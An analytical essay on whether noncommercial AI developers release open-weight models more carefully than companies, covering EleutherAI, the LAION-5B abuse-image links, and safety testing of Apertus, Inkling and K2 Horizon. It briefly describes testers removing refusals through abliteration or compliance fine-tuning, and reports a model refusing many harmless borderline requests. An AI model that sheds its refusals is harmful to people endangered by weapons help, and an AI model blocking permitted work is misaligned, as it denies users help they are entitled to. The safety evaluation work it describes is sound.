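### Who joined, and how far behind they were

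EleutherAI's members selected themselves, so they were not a random sample of people without a profit motive. Phang and colleagues write that people took part because they wanted a model like GPT-3 to be available for public use, study and scrutiny. Purohit described himself as one of the "salty people" who had not been given access to GPT-3. Nora Belrose, who later led some of the group's interpretability research, said she strongly disagreed with alignment researchers who think open models are bad for the world, and welcomed EleutherAI's long support for openness.

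People who thought that publishing model weights was reckless had little reason to volunteer for a project that released them, and members who came to think so could leave. EleutherAI's willingness to publish may therefore reflect who joined and stayed more than the absence of shareholders. A charity that recruited only people worried about proliferation would also have no profit motive, but it would probably publish much less. The same problem affects companies, since engineers who believe in open models may prefer employers that release them.

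The models' weakness makes the record even harder to interpret. When GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022, it was the largest language model anyone could freely download, but it had less than an eighth as many parameters as GPT-3, which was more than a year and a half old. By the end of that year it was in a three-way tie for sixth place among freely available models. A group that publishes such a model after brief testing may be careless, or it may have judged correctly that more testing would find little. Its decision is poor evidence of what it would do with a model that could help someone make a weapon.

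These projects may lag in capability because they do not seek profit. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that by 2025 OpenAI had spent over $100 million on training its latest model, more than 30 times what EleutherAI could spend on everything in a year. If only the prospect of profit attracts that much money, the profit motive adds to the danger by funding more powerful models, even if it does not make developers less careful with the models they have. Comparing only models of equal ability would hide this effect, though it would answer the narrower question of whether shareholders make a developer careless.

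The funding gap may also matter less than it once did. Biderman pointed out that DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for about $6 million, which some non-profits could afford, although EleutherAI could not. If a charity trained a near-frontier model at that price, its decision on whether to release the weights would be far more informative than any decision EleutherAI made in 2021 or 2022.

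Until that happens, the best way to isolate the profit motive is to compare volunteers, public institutes and companies that all publish their weights, matching their models as closely as possible by date and ability.

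## Whether noncommercial developers took more care than companies

A developer can take care by checking a model for dangers before publishing it, or by withholding a model it could have published. Withholding is hard to judge from the record, because a group without the computers to train a dangerous model will never publish one, however careless its members are.

### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

In 2019 Connor Leahy believed he had copied the largest version of GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI was then withholding. He was a student, a year away from co-founding EleutherAI, and he used chips that Google lent to researchers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that he had trained his copy for about a week on hardware more powerful than OpenAI's. The project took him around 200 hours and cost him 600 to 800 euros. He put his code online, with samples of the model's writing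 and instructions for rebuilding the training text, and announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July.

Leahy also asked readers to talk him out of publishing. Three OpenAI employees spent an hour with him, and he came away impressed by them but still intending to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, then changed his mind with an argument that did not require GPT-2 to be dangerous. Shlegeris argued that someone will eventually build a dangerous model, and by then researchers need to be in the habit of respecting one another's decisions to wait. If they ridicule anyone who delays and reward whoever publishes first, he argued, everyone will cut back on precautions to keep up. Leahy dropped his plan six days after announcing it, although he still stood by most of his original case for release.

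Leahy could have acted alone, but he shared his reasoning, listened to people who disagreed and deferred to them. This is close to the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues proposed for the unilateralist's curse. He had no revenue to lose by waiting, which may have made it easier to defer.

The copy he withheld was also much weaker than he had thought. With OpenAI's help, he retested it and published the results in *Addendum*. The scores below measure how badly each model predicts text from three standard collections, so lower is better. A score of 8.63 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight or nine equally likely words.

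| Test text | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy admitted that he had let test text leak into his training data, had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand, and had published samples from a half-trained version. He thought the copy less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still withheld it, a decision he called mostly symbolic, partly because someone might use it as a head start on training a better model and partly because publishing it would have undermined what he had just argued.

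Leahy held back only until OpenAI published the full GPT-2 that November, then released his inferior version too, according to his code page as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. He had already published a model slightly larger than the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. To his credit, he was willing to follow a company's judgement about what was safe, but this meant that the company set the standard.

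Two master's students who also had no profit motive made the opposite choice. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they reproduced GPT-2, despite having no experience of language modelling, and released the result. They argued that many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best tool for countering text written by such models. After their release, Leahy's decision to withhold his model could no longer keep a model like GPT-2 from anyone.

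### What OpenAI and Meta did

OpenAI carried out most of the GPT-2 release after setting up its for-profit arm. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, gathered evidence between releases, and reported the findings when it released the last and largest version.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a scale of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI took the smaller second increase as a reason to release the full version. It also trained a program that recognised the full version's text about 95% of the time, which it considered too unreliable to use alone. It published this detector knowing that people could use it to practise evading detection.

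A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI released the full model anyway, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that other developers had released larger models since August. It also wanted to complete the staged release as an example for others. No finding seems to have changed OpenAI's plan, so it's unclear how bad a result would have had to be to change it.

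Even so, OpenAI collected more evidence about misuse than EleutherAI offered for its own releases. EleutherAI defended those releases mainly with arguments and by pointing to GPT-3's record.

Meta took an approach between OpenAI's and EleutherAI's by limiting OPT-175B and LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. LLaMA leaked within about a week of its announcement. Meta had tried to restrict access, which EleutherAI did not, but the restriction depended on every recipient keeping the weights private. The terms also banned commercial use, which protected Meta's business as well as the public, so the restriction is not clear evidence of caution.

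### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI set out to match GPT-3's 175 billion parameters but never trained a model larger than GPT-NeoX-20B. If it stopped because a larger model might be dangerous, this would be the volunteers' most important act of restraint. A participant has given five reasons for the decision, and only one was a wish not to hasten the arrival of much more powerful AI. The group's circumstances alone could explain why it stopped.

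The worldwide shortage of processors and the difficulty of keeping volunteers working were obstacles. The founders also left for Conjecture and OpenAI.

EleutherAI also had less need to build a model of GPT-3's size once Meta and BigScience had done so. It notes that members of its community contributed to BLOOM, BigScience's model, so those members are unlikely to have objected strongly to anyone publishing a model of that size.

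EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* later set out conditions for taking on a project. Volunteers and partners had to be enthusiastic about it, and either EleutherAI had to be unusually well placed to do it or other researchers had to be neglecting it. The group also had to believe that the project would not increase the overall existential risk from AI, and it promised to check this even for work that looked like safety research. This last condition is serious, and stricter than the exception for a quadrillion-parameter model in the group's 2021 post. But it is hard to apply, because it includes no test or level of ability that would stop a project and leaves the judgement to the people who want to do the work.

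EleutherAI wrote the rule after its founders had left, so the rule cannot explain an earlier decision to stop. A larger language model would probably have failed the rule by then anyway, since Meta and BigScience had already built one. The wish not to advance timelines may have been sincere and still have made no difference. Testing this would require knowing what the group would have done with idle processors, willing staff and no rival model, but those three conditions never held at once.

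### Research that anyone could read

EleutherAI did nearly all its research on a public chat server, which made it harder to hold back an idea than a model. A group can debate whether to publish a model's weights before doing so, but messages on a public server are public as soon as people post them. Phang and colleagues conceded that they could not screen all of the conversation for dual-use information (knowledge that serves harmful as well as useful purposes), and they thought the stakes might include "catastrophic or even existential risks".

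The openness that made the server productive also made such a slip more serious. Members shared half-tested ideas and failed experiments that a conventional laboratory would never publish. Phang and colleagues also feared that well-funded laboratories would take ideas from the server and carry them out faster than volunteers could. They treated this as a problem of credit, but for a dangerous idea it would also be a safety problem, because those best equipped to use the idea could read it as soon as its author posted it.

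Leahy says EleutherAI kept chain-of-thought prompting to itself for a time, so its members were able to keep quiet about a discovery they recognised as important. They presumably did this by leaving it out of the public channels. Such discretion depends on someone noticing the danger before mentioning the idea, whereas staff at a company such as Conjecture can talk freely among themselves and decide later what to release. Companies mostly keep research private to protect their business, but the secrecy still gives them time to reconsider.

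### The abuse images behind LAION-5B

The most serious lapse by a noncommercial developer involved training data. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion captioned images released by the non-profit LAION, included links to photographs of child sexual abuse.

Possessing such photographs is a crime, so Thiel could not download the collection to inspect it. LAION had run a classifier over its pictures and published a score for how likely each was to be unsafe. Thiel selected entries with very high scores and submitted their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He then searched the index for pictures that closely resembled the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify his findings. He counted 3,226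 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The real number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprints can identify only images that investigators have already catalogued.

That is fewer than one entry in a million, which helps explain how LAION missed the images but does not excuse the failure. LAION had the scores Thiel used to find them and could have sought the same outside checks before publishing. Instead, it distributed the index for well over a year, and anyone who downloaded the pictures in bulk risked unknowingly acquiring illegal material.

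LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the index with lists from Stanford, the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed by the study. New downloads no longer included these links, but LAION could not change old copies of the index or undo the training of image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, that had already used part of it.

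LAION had no profit motive and still clearly wasn't careful enough, but that doesn't show that companies were more careful. Stability AI built a commercial product on the same data without reporting the problem. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published the whole index along with its safety scores. Outsiders can't examine a company's private image collection this way, so any count of known lapses is biased against the developers who disclose most. The lack of a similar scandal over private collections may mean only that nobody outside the companies could look.

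### Developers that publish their weights today

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Apple both released small open models in early 2024. Ai2 acknowledged in *OLMo* (2024) that people might use its model to cause harm, but released it on permissive terms because comparable models were already available on such terms and a stricter licence would not have removed the risk. It also expected openness to speed up research on preventing harm. Apple, one of the world's most profitable companies, released its models in *OpenELM* (2024) "without any safety guarantees" and told users to do their own thorough safety testing. Neither developer seems to have thought that a small model called for much caution, and they were probably right.

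The stakes are higher with recent models. The table compares three from noncommercial developers with four from companies. A dash marks a gap in the comparison and does not mean that the developer did nothing.

| Model | Developer | Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Training data | Data filtering | Safety training | Conditions for withholding a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 (non-profit) | – | Published | – | – | – |
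| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | Yes, also with refusals removed; three outside testers | Published | Removes personal data and restricted material; respects opt-outs | Yes, guided by a published charter | Safety lead's recommendation informs each release decision |
| K2 Horizon | IFM (university institute) | None mentioned in flagship's model card or launch statement | Published for the 7-billion model; promised for the flagship | – | – | None mentioned in the same documents |
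| gpt-oss | OpenAI (company) | Yes, also after fine-tuning for harmful use | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek (company) | – | – | – | Refuses blunt requests; much weaker against disguised ones | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (company) | – | – | – | Helped government testers with attacks without refusing | – |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines (company) | Yes, also with refusals removed; four outside testers | Described in general terms | Yes, partly for safety | Yes | Promised but not yet published |

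The public record is fullest for Apertus and Inkling, which also have the most similar testing procedures.

Apertus is a language model from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (2025), the report on its first version, calls it the first state-of-the-art model from a fully open, publicly funded academic consortium. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team decided whether to release the current version, which comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Testers examined every candidate for release by hand and gave the decision-makers the results, along with a recommendation from the head of safety and security.

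They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, choosing Serbian because it has relatively little training text and a different alphabet. For the most serious misuses, they also tested abliterated copies of the model, from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. Tests on these copies show what a determined user could get out of the model, not just how it behaves as delivered.

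The abliterated copies produced realistic-looking recipes for chemical and other weapons, but none that the team examined contained enough information to build a weapon at home, or any information that was not already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, found the model of limited use for hacking and much less useful than other common open-weight models. The team also gave the Swiss defence ministry's cyber research centre and Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute that deals with nuclear, biological and chemical threats, early access to the model. Apertus did worse in Serbian, refusing fewer weapons requests and failing to warn users about harmful health advice.

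Training the models to follow human preferences made them refuse much more. On a set of borderline requests, the 8-billion-parameter version's refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 79%. Some of those requests deserved a refusal, but such a large jump probably means the model also refuses many harmless ones. The same training did not reduce the model's hazardous knowledge. Its score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons and hacking, went from 50.7% to 53.4%. Someone who removed the refusals would therefore have a model with as much hazardous knowledge as before.

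The review had gaps too. Xu and colleagues excluded making biological weapons from their main threat scenario because it requires specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the parts are so hard to obtain. They reported no results from their manual tests on suicide and self-harm because they could not be sure the tests measured the right thing. They had also planned to use a benchmark on how people relate to AI systems but did not finish setting it up in time, so evidently a university consortium can also launch before completing its planned safety tests.

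Inkling is a much larger model, with 975 billion parameters, from Thinking Machines, the company founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. The company tested whether Inkling knew about weapons and hacking and could use that knowledge. It also gave the model harmful prompts, and harmless ones that resembled them, in 17 languages, using text, pictures and sound. Four outside organisations then tried to make it misbehave. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules, Handshake AI studied its effect on vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested it on weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

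The company also fine-tuned copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and repeated the dangerous-ability tests. Fine-tuning for compliance goes further than abliteration because it can teach a model new behaviour as well as remove an old one. The company credits the framework for this kind of test to OpenAI, which developed it in 2025 to estimate the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss. The altered copies of Inkling were no more helpful on weapons or hacking than existing open models. A well-equipped attacker could still train Inkling on specialist material that the company did not use.

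Apertus has the clear advantage on data. Anyone can download everything the Swiss team trained on. The team excluded websites whose owners had opted out of automated collection, even if they did so after the data was first collected, and it used a training method that discourages the model from memorising passages word for word. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says only that the data came from public sources, third parties and artificial generation, and that the company filtered some of it for safety. If Inkling's training data contained something like the links in LAION-5B, outsiders could not find them.

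Publishing everything also lets outsiders check a model after release. Ai2, which says it is "not here to make profits", lists what independent researchers have found by studying its open models, including unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. Such checks can improve the next model, but they complement testing before release rather than replace it, because developers cannot retrieve a model they have already published.

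### Matching the models by ability

Inkling is far more capable than Apertus, so it needed more testing. With its optional reasoning mode off, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus solved 10% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition. Inkling, at close to its highest effort, scored 97.1% on the 2026 edition. The settings favour Inkling, but they can't account for all the difference. Xu and colleagues argue that tests for biological and nuclear weapons matter for frontier models but are not a main concern for a medium-sized one. Their review was thorough for a model like Apertus but would have been inadequate for one like Inkling.

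K2 Horizon is a better match for Inkling. Its developer, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), belongs to a university in Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). IFM is separate from EleutherAI, although one news report has confused them. IFM released K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026, seven weeks after Inkling and under the same permissive licence. *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, IFM's model card for a compressed version of the flagship, compares K2 Horizon with Inkling.

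| Test | K2 Horizon | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Expert-level questions, without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| Work at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Professional tasks, on a chess-style rating (GDPVal-AA) | 1,441 | 1,234 |

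These are IFM's figures, and Thinking Machines reports 63.8% for Inkling on the command-line test. On either figure, K2 Horizon is about as capable as Inkling overall and better at using the command line, which hacking agents also need to do. It therefore should have been tested at least as much as Inkling.

Yet neither the model card nor the launch statement from MBZUAI (2026) reports any tests for weapons knowledge, hacking or loss of control. IFM may have run such tests and described them elsewhere, but someone deciding whether to use the model would naturally look at its card. Inkling's card has a section on safety, so of these two closely matched models, the company's came with much better evidence of care.

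IFM is more open about training, though not yet as open as it claims. It said at launch that every model in the family comes with its weights, code, training data and methodology. But the flagship's card says that the training data and code "will be released". IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* describes both as already public for one of the smaller models, so outsiders can currently check the most capable model least.

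A single pair cannot establish a general rule, and IFM is very different from a group of volunteers on a chat server. MBZUAI says the release "cements the UAE's leadership" in building advanced AI systems. A state-backed institute that wants to overtake foreign rivals has a reason to hurry even without shareholders. The pair is therefore better evidence that removing profit does not by itself make developers careful than it is evidence that companies are generally more careful.

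Companies also differ widely from one another. Thinking Machines ran several models through FORTRESS, a test that mixes disguised harmful requests with innocent ones. On the harmful requests, where a higher score means safer answers, Inkling scored 78.0%, Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of Kimi K3, scored 65.6%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. All three scored above 98% on StrongREJECT, an older test that the card also includes, so it does little to distinguish current models. DeepSeek's low score on FORTRESS does not mean the model is weak, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) claims that its strongest setting beats all earlier open models across reasoning tests and matches leading closed ones on many of them.

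Thinking Machines published the comparison and its own model scored best among the open ones, so the exact ranking deserves some suspicion. But a gap of 42 points between two companies that both publish their weights is too large to dismiss for that reason. When companies differ this much from each other, only a very large effect of motive would be visible, and three noncommercial developers are too few to reveal it. The refusal scores also measure only part of a developer's care. Refusals are easy to remove, so a developer might reasonably focus on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead.

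### Measuring a model against those already released

Noncommercial and commercial developers use much the same standard when they decide whether to release a model. They consider marginal risk, which is the harm a release would add to what people can already do with other tools. Ai2 reasoned this way about OLMo in 2024. Xu and colleagues decided not to block Apertus over its faults with health advice and false claims about private individuals, because it did better than other common open-weight models. Thinking Machines released Inkling after concluding that it would add no material risk beyond that of existing open models.

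The standard is sensible for any one decision, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is easy to download. But when developers apply it one after another, the danger can grow without any of them being responsible. Suppose each new model makes some kind of attack 5% easier than the best model before it, and each developer regards 5% as immaterial. After 15 releases, the attack is about twice as easy. The standard also lets the least careful developer decide for the rest, because once it has published a dangerous model, everyone else can use that model to justify releasing their own.

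Thinking Machines acknowledges part of the problem, saying that a finding of no added danger is important but insufficient and that it also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangers easier to exploit. Although it proposes staged releases, it published Inkling's weights on launch day, and it has not yet said what result would make it stop. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) suggests that the company may decide model by model whether to release weights, and notes that Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2.

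## Whether volunteers sped up the spread of capable models

A release that adds little danger by itself can still matter if it leads to more capable models sooner. EleutherAI thought its work would not do this, because others would soon copy GPT-3 anyway. Ben Cottier tested that belief in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study he finished in December 2022. He examined how long others took to match GPT-3, what slowed them down and what helped them.

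### Nine models and about thirty experts

Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models. He spent roughly 500 hours working mainly from public documents, and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses all its weights for every word, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about three times that. Seven of the nine models met this definition. The two that did not were GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's largest model, and PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model.

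He used "diffusion" to mean one developer acquiring something that another already had, such as a model, a dataset, code or an idea. This could happen because the original developer published it, or because another developer replicated it, got a result at least as good with a slightly different method, or arrived at the same idea independently. He left out leaks and theft. As of 2022 he knew of no part they had played in diffusion, but LLaMA leaked within months.

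DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. Cottier identified nine GPT-3-like models that other developers built before May 2022, none of which had widely available weights. Then Meta offered researchers OPT-175B, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier counted it as the first successful replication and the first model as good as GPT-3 with shared weights. He was 85% confident that no academic group, very small company, independent group or state laboratory working alone had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model. BLOOM was not an exception, because Hugging Face and French state agencies had supported it.

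The 23-month figure depends on a generous comparison. Cottier required a replica to score within 2% of the original, and OPT-175B was about 2% worse on the 14 tests where he had scores for both models. He admitted choosing that threshold partly because Meta had called its model comparable to GPT-3 in *OPT* (2022). In January 2023 he added a note saying OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. He also told a commenter that he would probably no longer count OPT-175B as a successful replication.

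If OPT-175B doesn't count, the first model with shared weights to match GPT-3 was probably GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu announced in August 2022, about 26 months after GPT-3. Researchers had to apply for its weights, as they did for OPT-175B's. The project also still had a company behind it.

Cottier also acknowledged that many of his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten and that he drew general conclusions from a few cases in one field. On the cover sheet of his database, he warned that the data were incomplete and that he had not always used the most reliable sources. His dates and lists of developers are therefore much more reliable than his guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

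### Why copying GPT-3 was hard

Computing was the main barrier, followed by the skill to use it. Cottier estimated that computing for a typical GPT-3-like model cost 16 times as much as the developers' salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. By his estimates, the cost fell quickly between GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

| | GPT-3, 2020 | OPT-175B, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
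| All computing, including trials | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

His estimate of the cost of GPT-3's final run is well above the often-quoted $4.6 million, with a range of $5 million to $33 million. Most of the saving came from better chips. Nvidia's A100, which Meta used, could be up to six times as efficient for this work as the older V100 that OpenAI used.

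Cottier also worked out how skill affects the bill. His formula for the total cost of computing, *B*, is:

*B* = *K* × *Q* × *C* × *D* / *U*

*Q* is the number of operations in the final training run, and *C* is the rental price per operation if the chips run at full speed. *D* is the share of the list price that the developer pays. *U* is the fraction of full speed that the developer achieves, and *K* is the project's total computing divided by the computing in the final run. For a model like GPT-3 on rented A100 chips, *Q* × *C* is about $820,000.

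The first two rows of the table below use Cottier's examples. The third applies the formula to EleutherAI, using the efficiency it reported for GPT-NeoX-20B and the discount for renting chips for a year.

| Developer | *K* | *D* | *U* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | $1.0 million |
| Small team with some experience | 5 | 0.63 | 0.30 | $8.6 million |
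| EleutherAI, at its GPT-NeoX-20B efficiency | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.375 | $2.1 million |

On these figures, the volunteers were closer in skill to a leading laboratory than to an ordinary small team. They might have matched GPT-3 for about $2 million in rented computing, but they did not have the money and depended on what CoreWeave could supply. A model nearly nine times larger would probably also have brought new problems. Biderman told Cottier that the group had trained several smaller models first and "probably got a bit lucky". Sid Black, who did most of the work, put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40 to 50%. Cottier thought this estimate was overconfident, but still gave the team more than a 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 if it had had enough computing from the start.

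DeepMind made the task cheaper in March 2022, when it published its Chinchilla paper on efficient training. The paper gives a formula for a model's prediction error, *L*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*T*^0.28

For GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives an error of about 2.00. It gives the same error for a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *T* operations, so the smaller model needs only a third as much computing. Equal prediction error does not guarantee equal performance on every task, but the formula implies that GPT-NeoX-20B was already large enough to match GPT-3 if trained on more text with more computing. By December 2022 Cottier thought that a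 group like EleutherAI could match GPT-3 if it could collect about a trillion tokens. A company's paper had done more than any volunteer release to bring that goal within reach.

### What helped developers catch up

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the most important accelerator, ahead of sponsored computing and open tools for training large models. OpenAI had tried to limit the publicity by delaying the GPT-3 paper and deliberately making it dull. Web searches for GPT-3 stayed near zero for about six weeks after the paper came out, then surged in July 2020, when early customers began posting examples of what the model could do, including writing working code. OpenAI's product seems to have caused most of the excitement, although EleutherAI blamed the paper for more than 99% of the damage.

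Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build large language models, but according to Cottier, they lacked knowledge of how useful the models were and how reliably they improved with size. He guessed that GPT-3 brought forward both laboratories' work on these models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. One former Google engineer told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but no surprise, while the DeepMind researcher Geoffrey Irving said it "did add an organizational push".

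Sponsored computing helped developers that were further behind. For example, CoreWeave provided processors, and French agencies provided roughly €3 million for BLOOM. Neither EleutherAI nor BigScience overtook the companies, and Cottier thought sponsorship had so far only helped such groups reach roughly where the leaders had been in 2020.

Open code also helped followers more than leaders. Cottier estimated that the lack of published code for training such models delayed EleutherAI's volunteers by two months on GPT-NeoX-20B (90% range one to six months) and Meta, which had more staff and experience, by two weeks on OPT-175B (one to six weeks). A shortage of ready-made training data delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks. Leading laboratories had their own private code, and Cottier was 90% confident that code released long after the original model would bring their next models forward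 by no more than a month.

The volunteers also copied many of the training settings OpenAI had published for GPT-3, such as how much the program adjusts the weights at each step, instead of running expensive tests to find their own. Cottier estimated that this saved them about a month in his summary, but two weeks in his more detailed chapter. He also estimated that publishing all such settings saves an imitator about 8% of its total computing.

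### Which dates would have moved

These estimates make it possible to guess when capable models would have spread without EleutherAI and BigScience. The answer depends on how capable the model is and who can get its weights.

Without EleutherAI's work, Meta would still have offered OPT-175B on request in the spring or summer of 2022. Meta's team used Nvidia's training code, so EleutherAI's code probably saved it little or no time. Some of the training text came from EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile. Cottier thought this might have saved Meta more than a week, although combining other people's data can also create work. Even if Meta had needed six more weeks for code and four more for data, it would have published OPT-175B by mid-July.

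It is harder to say whether BigScience brought forward the date when anyone could download a model of that class. Its model BLOOM, released in July 2022, was the first GPT-3-like model Cottier knew of that did not require approval. But the Russian company Yandex had published the weights of YaLM-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model, that June. Cottier's survey leaves it out, although its training run was probably large enough to meet his definition. If YaLM-100B counts, BigScience did not bring the date forward. If it doesn't, perhaps because most of its training text was Russian, the next such model after BLOOM was LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, so BigScience brought the date forward by about eight months.

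BLOOM's open download mattered less than those eight months suggest. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get OPT-175B on request, and that only hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and equipment to run any GPT-3-like model themselves. Someone who could run BLOOM, however, could produce 150 million words for about $240 of computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's service, though setting it up might take a strong computer-science graduate three months.

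The weights of a model clearly better than GPT-3 became available later, and from a company. As of 15 November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could download such a model without approval. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023. Meta took one of LLaMA's two collections of books from the Pile, the volunteers' dataset, but had ample resources to find other text. Without the volunteers, LLaMA would have come out at most a few weeks later.

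The volunteers made a clearer difference with weaker models. GPT-J-6B came out in June 2021, about six months before Meta published English models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely downloadable language model for only about three months, until Meta published the smaller versions of OPT, including one with 30 billion parameters.

| What people could obtain | What happened | Likely date without the volunteers |
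|---|---|---|
| English model of about 6 billion parameters | GPT-J-6B, June 2021 | December 2021 |
| English model of at least 20 billion parameters | GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | May 2022 |
| GPT-3-like model, on request | OPT-175B, May 2022 | May to mid-July 2022 |
| GPT-3-like model, for anyone | YaLM-100B, June 2022, or BLOOM, July 2022 | June 2022 if YaLM counts; otherwise March 2023 |
| Model clearly better than GPT-3 | LLaMA, February 2023; leaked in March | A few weeks later at most |

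Using the table to judge the volunteers' influence assumes that companies would have made the same decisions about sharing without them, which may be wrong. Cottier saw the releases by EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience as part of a common reaction against OpenAI's secrecy. Meta's paper *OPT* makes the same complaint as EleutherAI, that researchers could not properly study models without their weights. If EleutherAI's example helped persuade Meta to share, the volunteers had more influence than the dates suggest. Meta could equally have been reacting to OpenAI alone, and nobody has measured how much either influenced it.

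### The diffusion cascade

A developer can help others copy a model without publishing it, by sharing data, software, smaller models or details in research papers that make the next attempt easier. Cottier called this process a diffusion cascade and scored each kind of help from 1 to 5 for how much it had sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models.

| Kind of help | Score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Software for training large models | 5 | Megatron-LM (Nvidia); DeepSpeed (Microsoft) |
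| Methods described in research papers | 4 | Nvidia's 2021 paper on training across thousands of chips |
| Smaller models | 3 | GPT-2 (OpenAI); the smaller OPT models (Meta) |
| Datasets | 3 | The Pile (EleutherAI) |

A model like GPT-3 is too large for one chip, so programmers have to divide the work among hundreds of chips and keep them all busy. Nvidia's Megatron-LM has ready-made solutions for this. EleutherAI used it, as did the developers of OPT-175B, BLOOM and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo. Black found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed frustrating to adapt, but was glad to have them. The volunteers therefore relied more on company software than the leading companies did on volunteer software.

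Nvidia had a commercial reason to publish the code, since it encourages people to train models on Nvidia's chips. It did not release the weights of its own Megatron model, which some customers might have used instead of training their own. In this case, Nvidia had a profit motive to publish the part of the work that helped competitors most.

EleutherAI's main contribution to the cascade was the Pile, which its members assembled in their own time without funding. Meta used it, and Yandex took about a quarter of YaLM-100B's training text from it. Stability AI later trained one of its StableLM models with an adapted copy of the GPT-NeoX code, and a smaller developer in Japan adapted the code behind GPT-J for a Japanese model. These developers had other options, but free data and working code probably saved each of them weeks or months.

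Cottier concluded that developers who want to slow diffusion should restrict large datasets as well as weights. EleutherAI's releases show why this may be necessary, because more large models used its dataset, the Pile, than used the weights of its model GPT-NeoX-20B. Developers training a larger model normally start from scratch, so they have little use for an existing model's weights, but they can train any number of models on the same text.

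Volunteer data may have had a much larger effect on image generators, which Cottier did not study. One reader asked him whether GPT-3 was an unusually hard case, since smaller developers had quickly matched OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion had needed about a sixth of GPT-3's computing and had used newer chips, so training it might have cost about 1/36 as much. When computing costs so little, finding suitable data is a bigger part of the problem. Stability AI could use LAION's free image index, and it released Stable Diffusion four months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Nobody has estimated how long Stability AI would have needed without LAION, but the delay could easily have been longer than the few weeks that Meta might have lost without the Pile.

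### Who spreads capable models now

Cottier thought it 70% likely that at least one developer, possibly Meta, would stay within a year of the best language models over the following five years and deliberately share its own. Several companies, many of them Chinese, have since shared models that trailed the best by less than a year.

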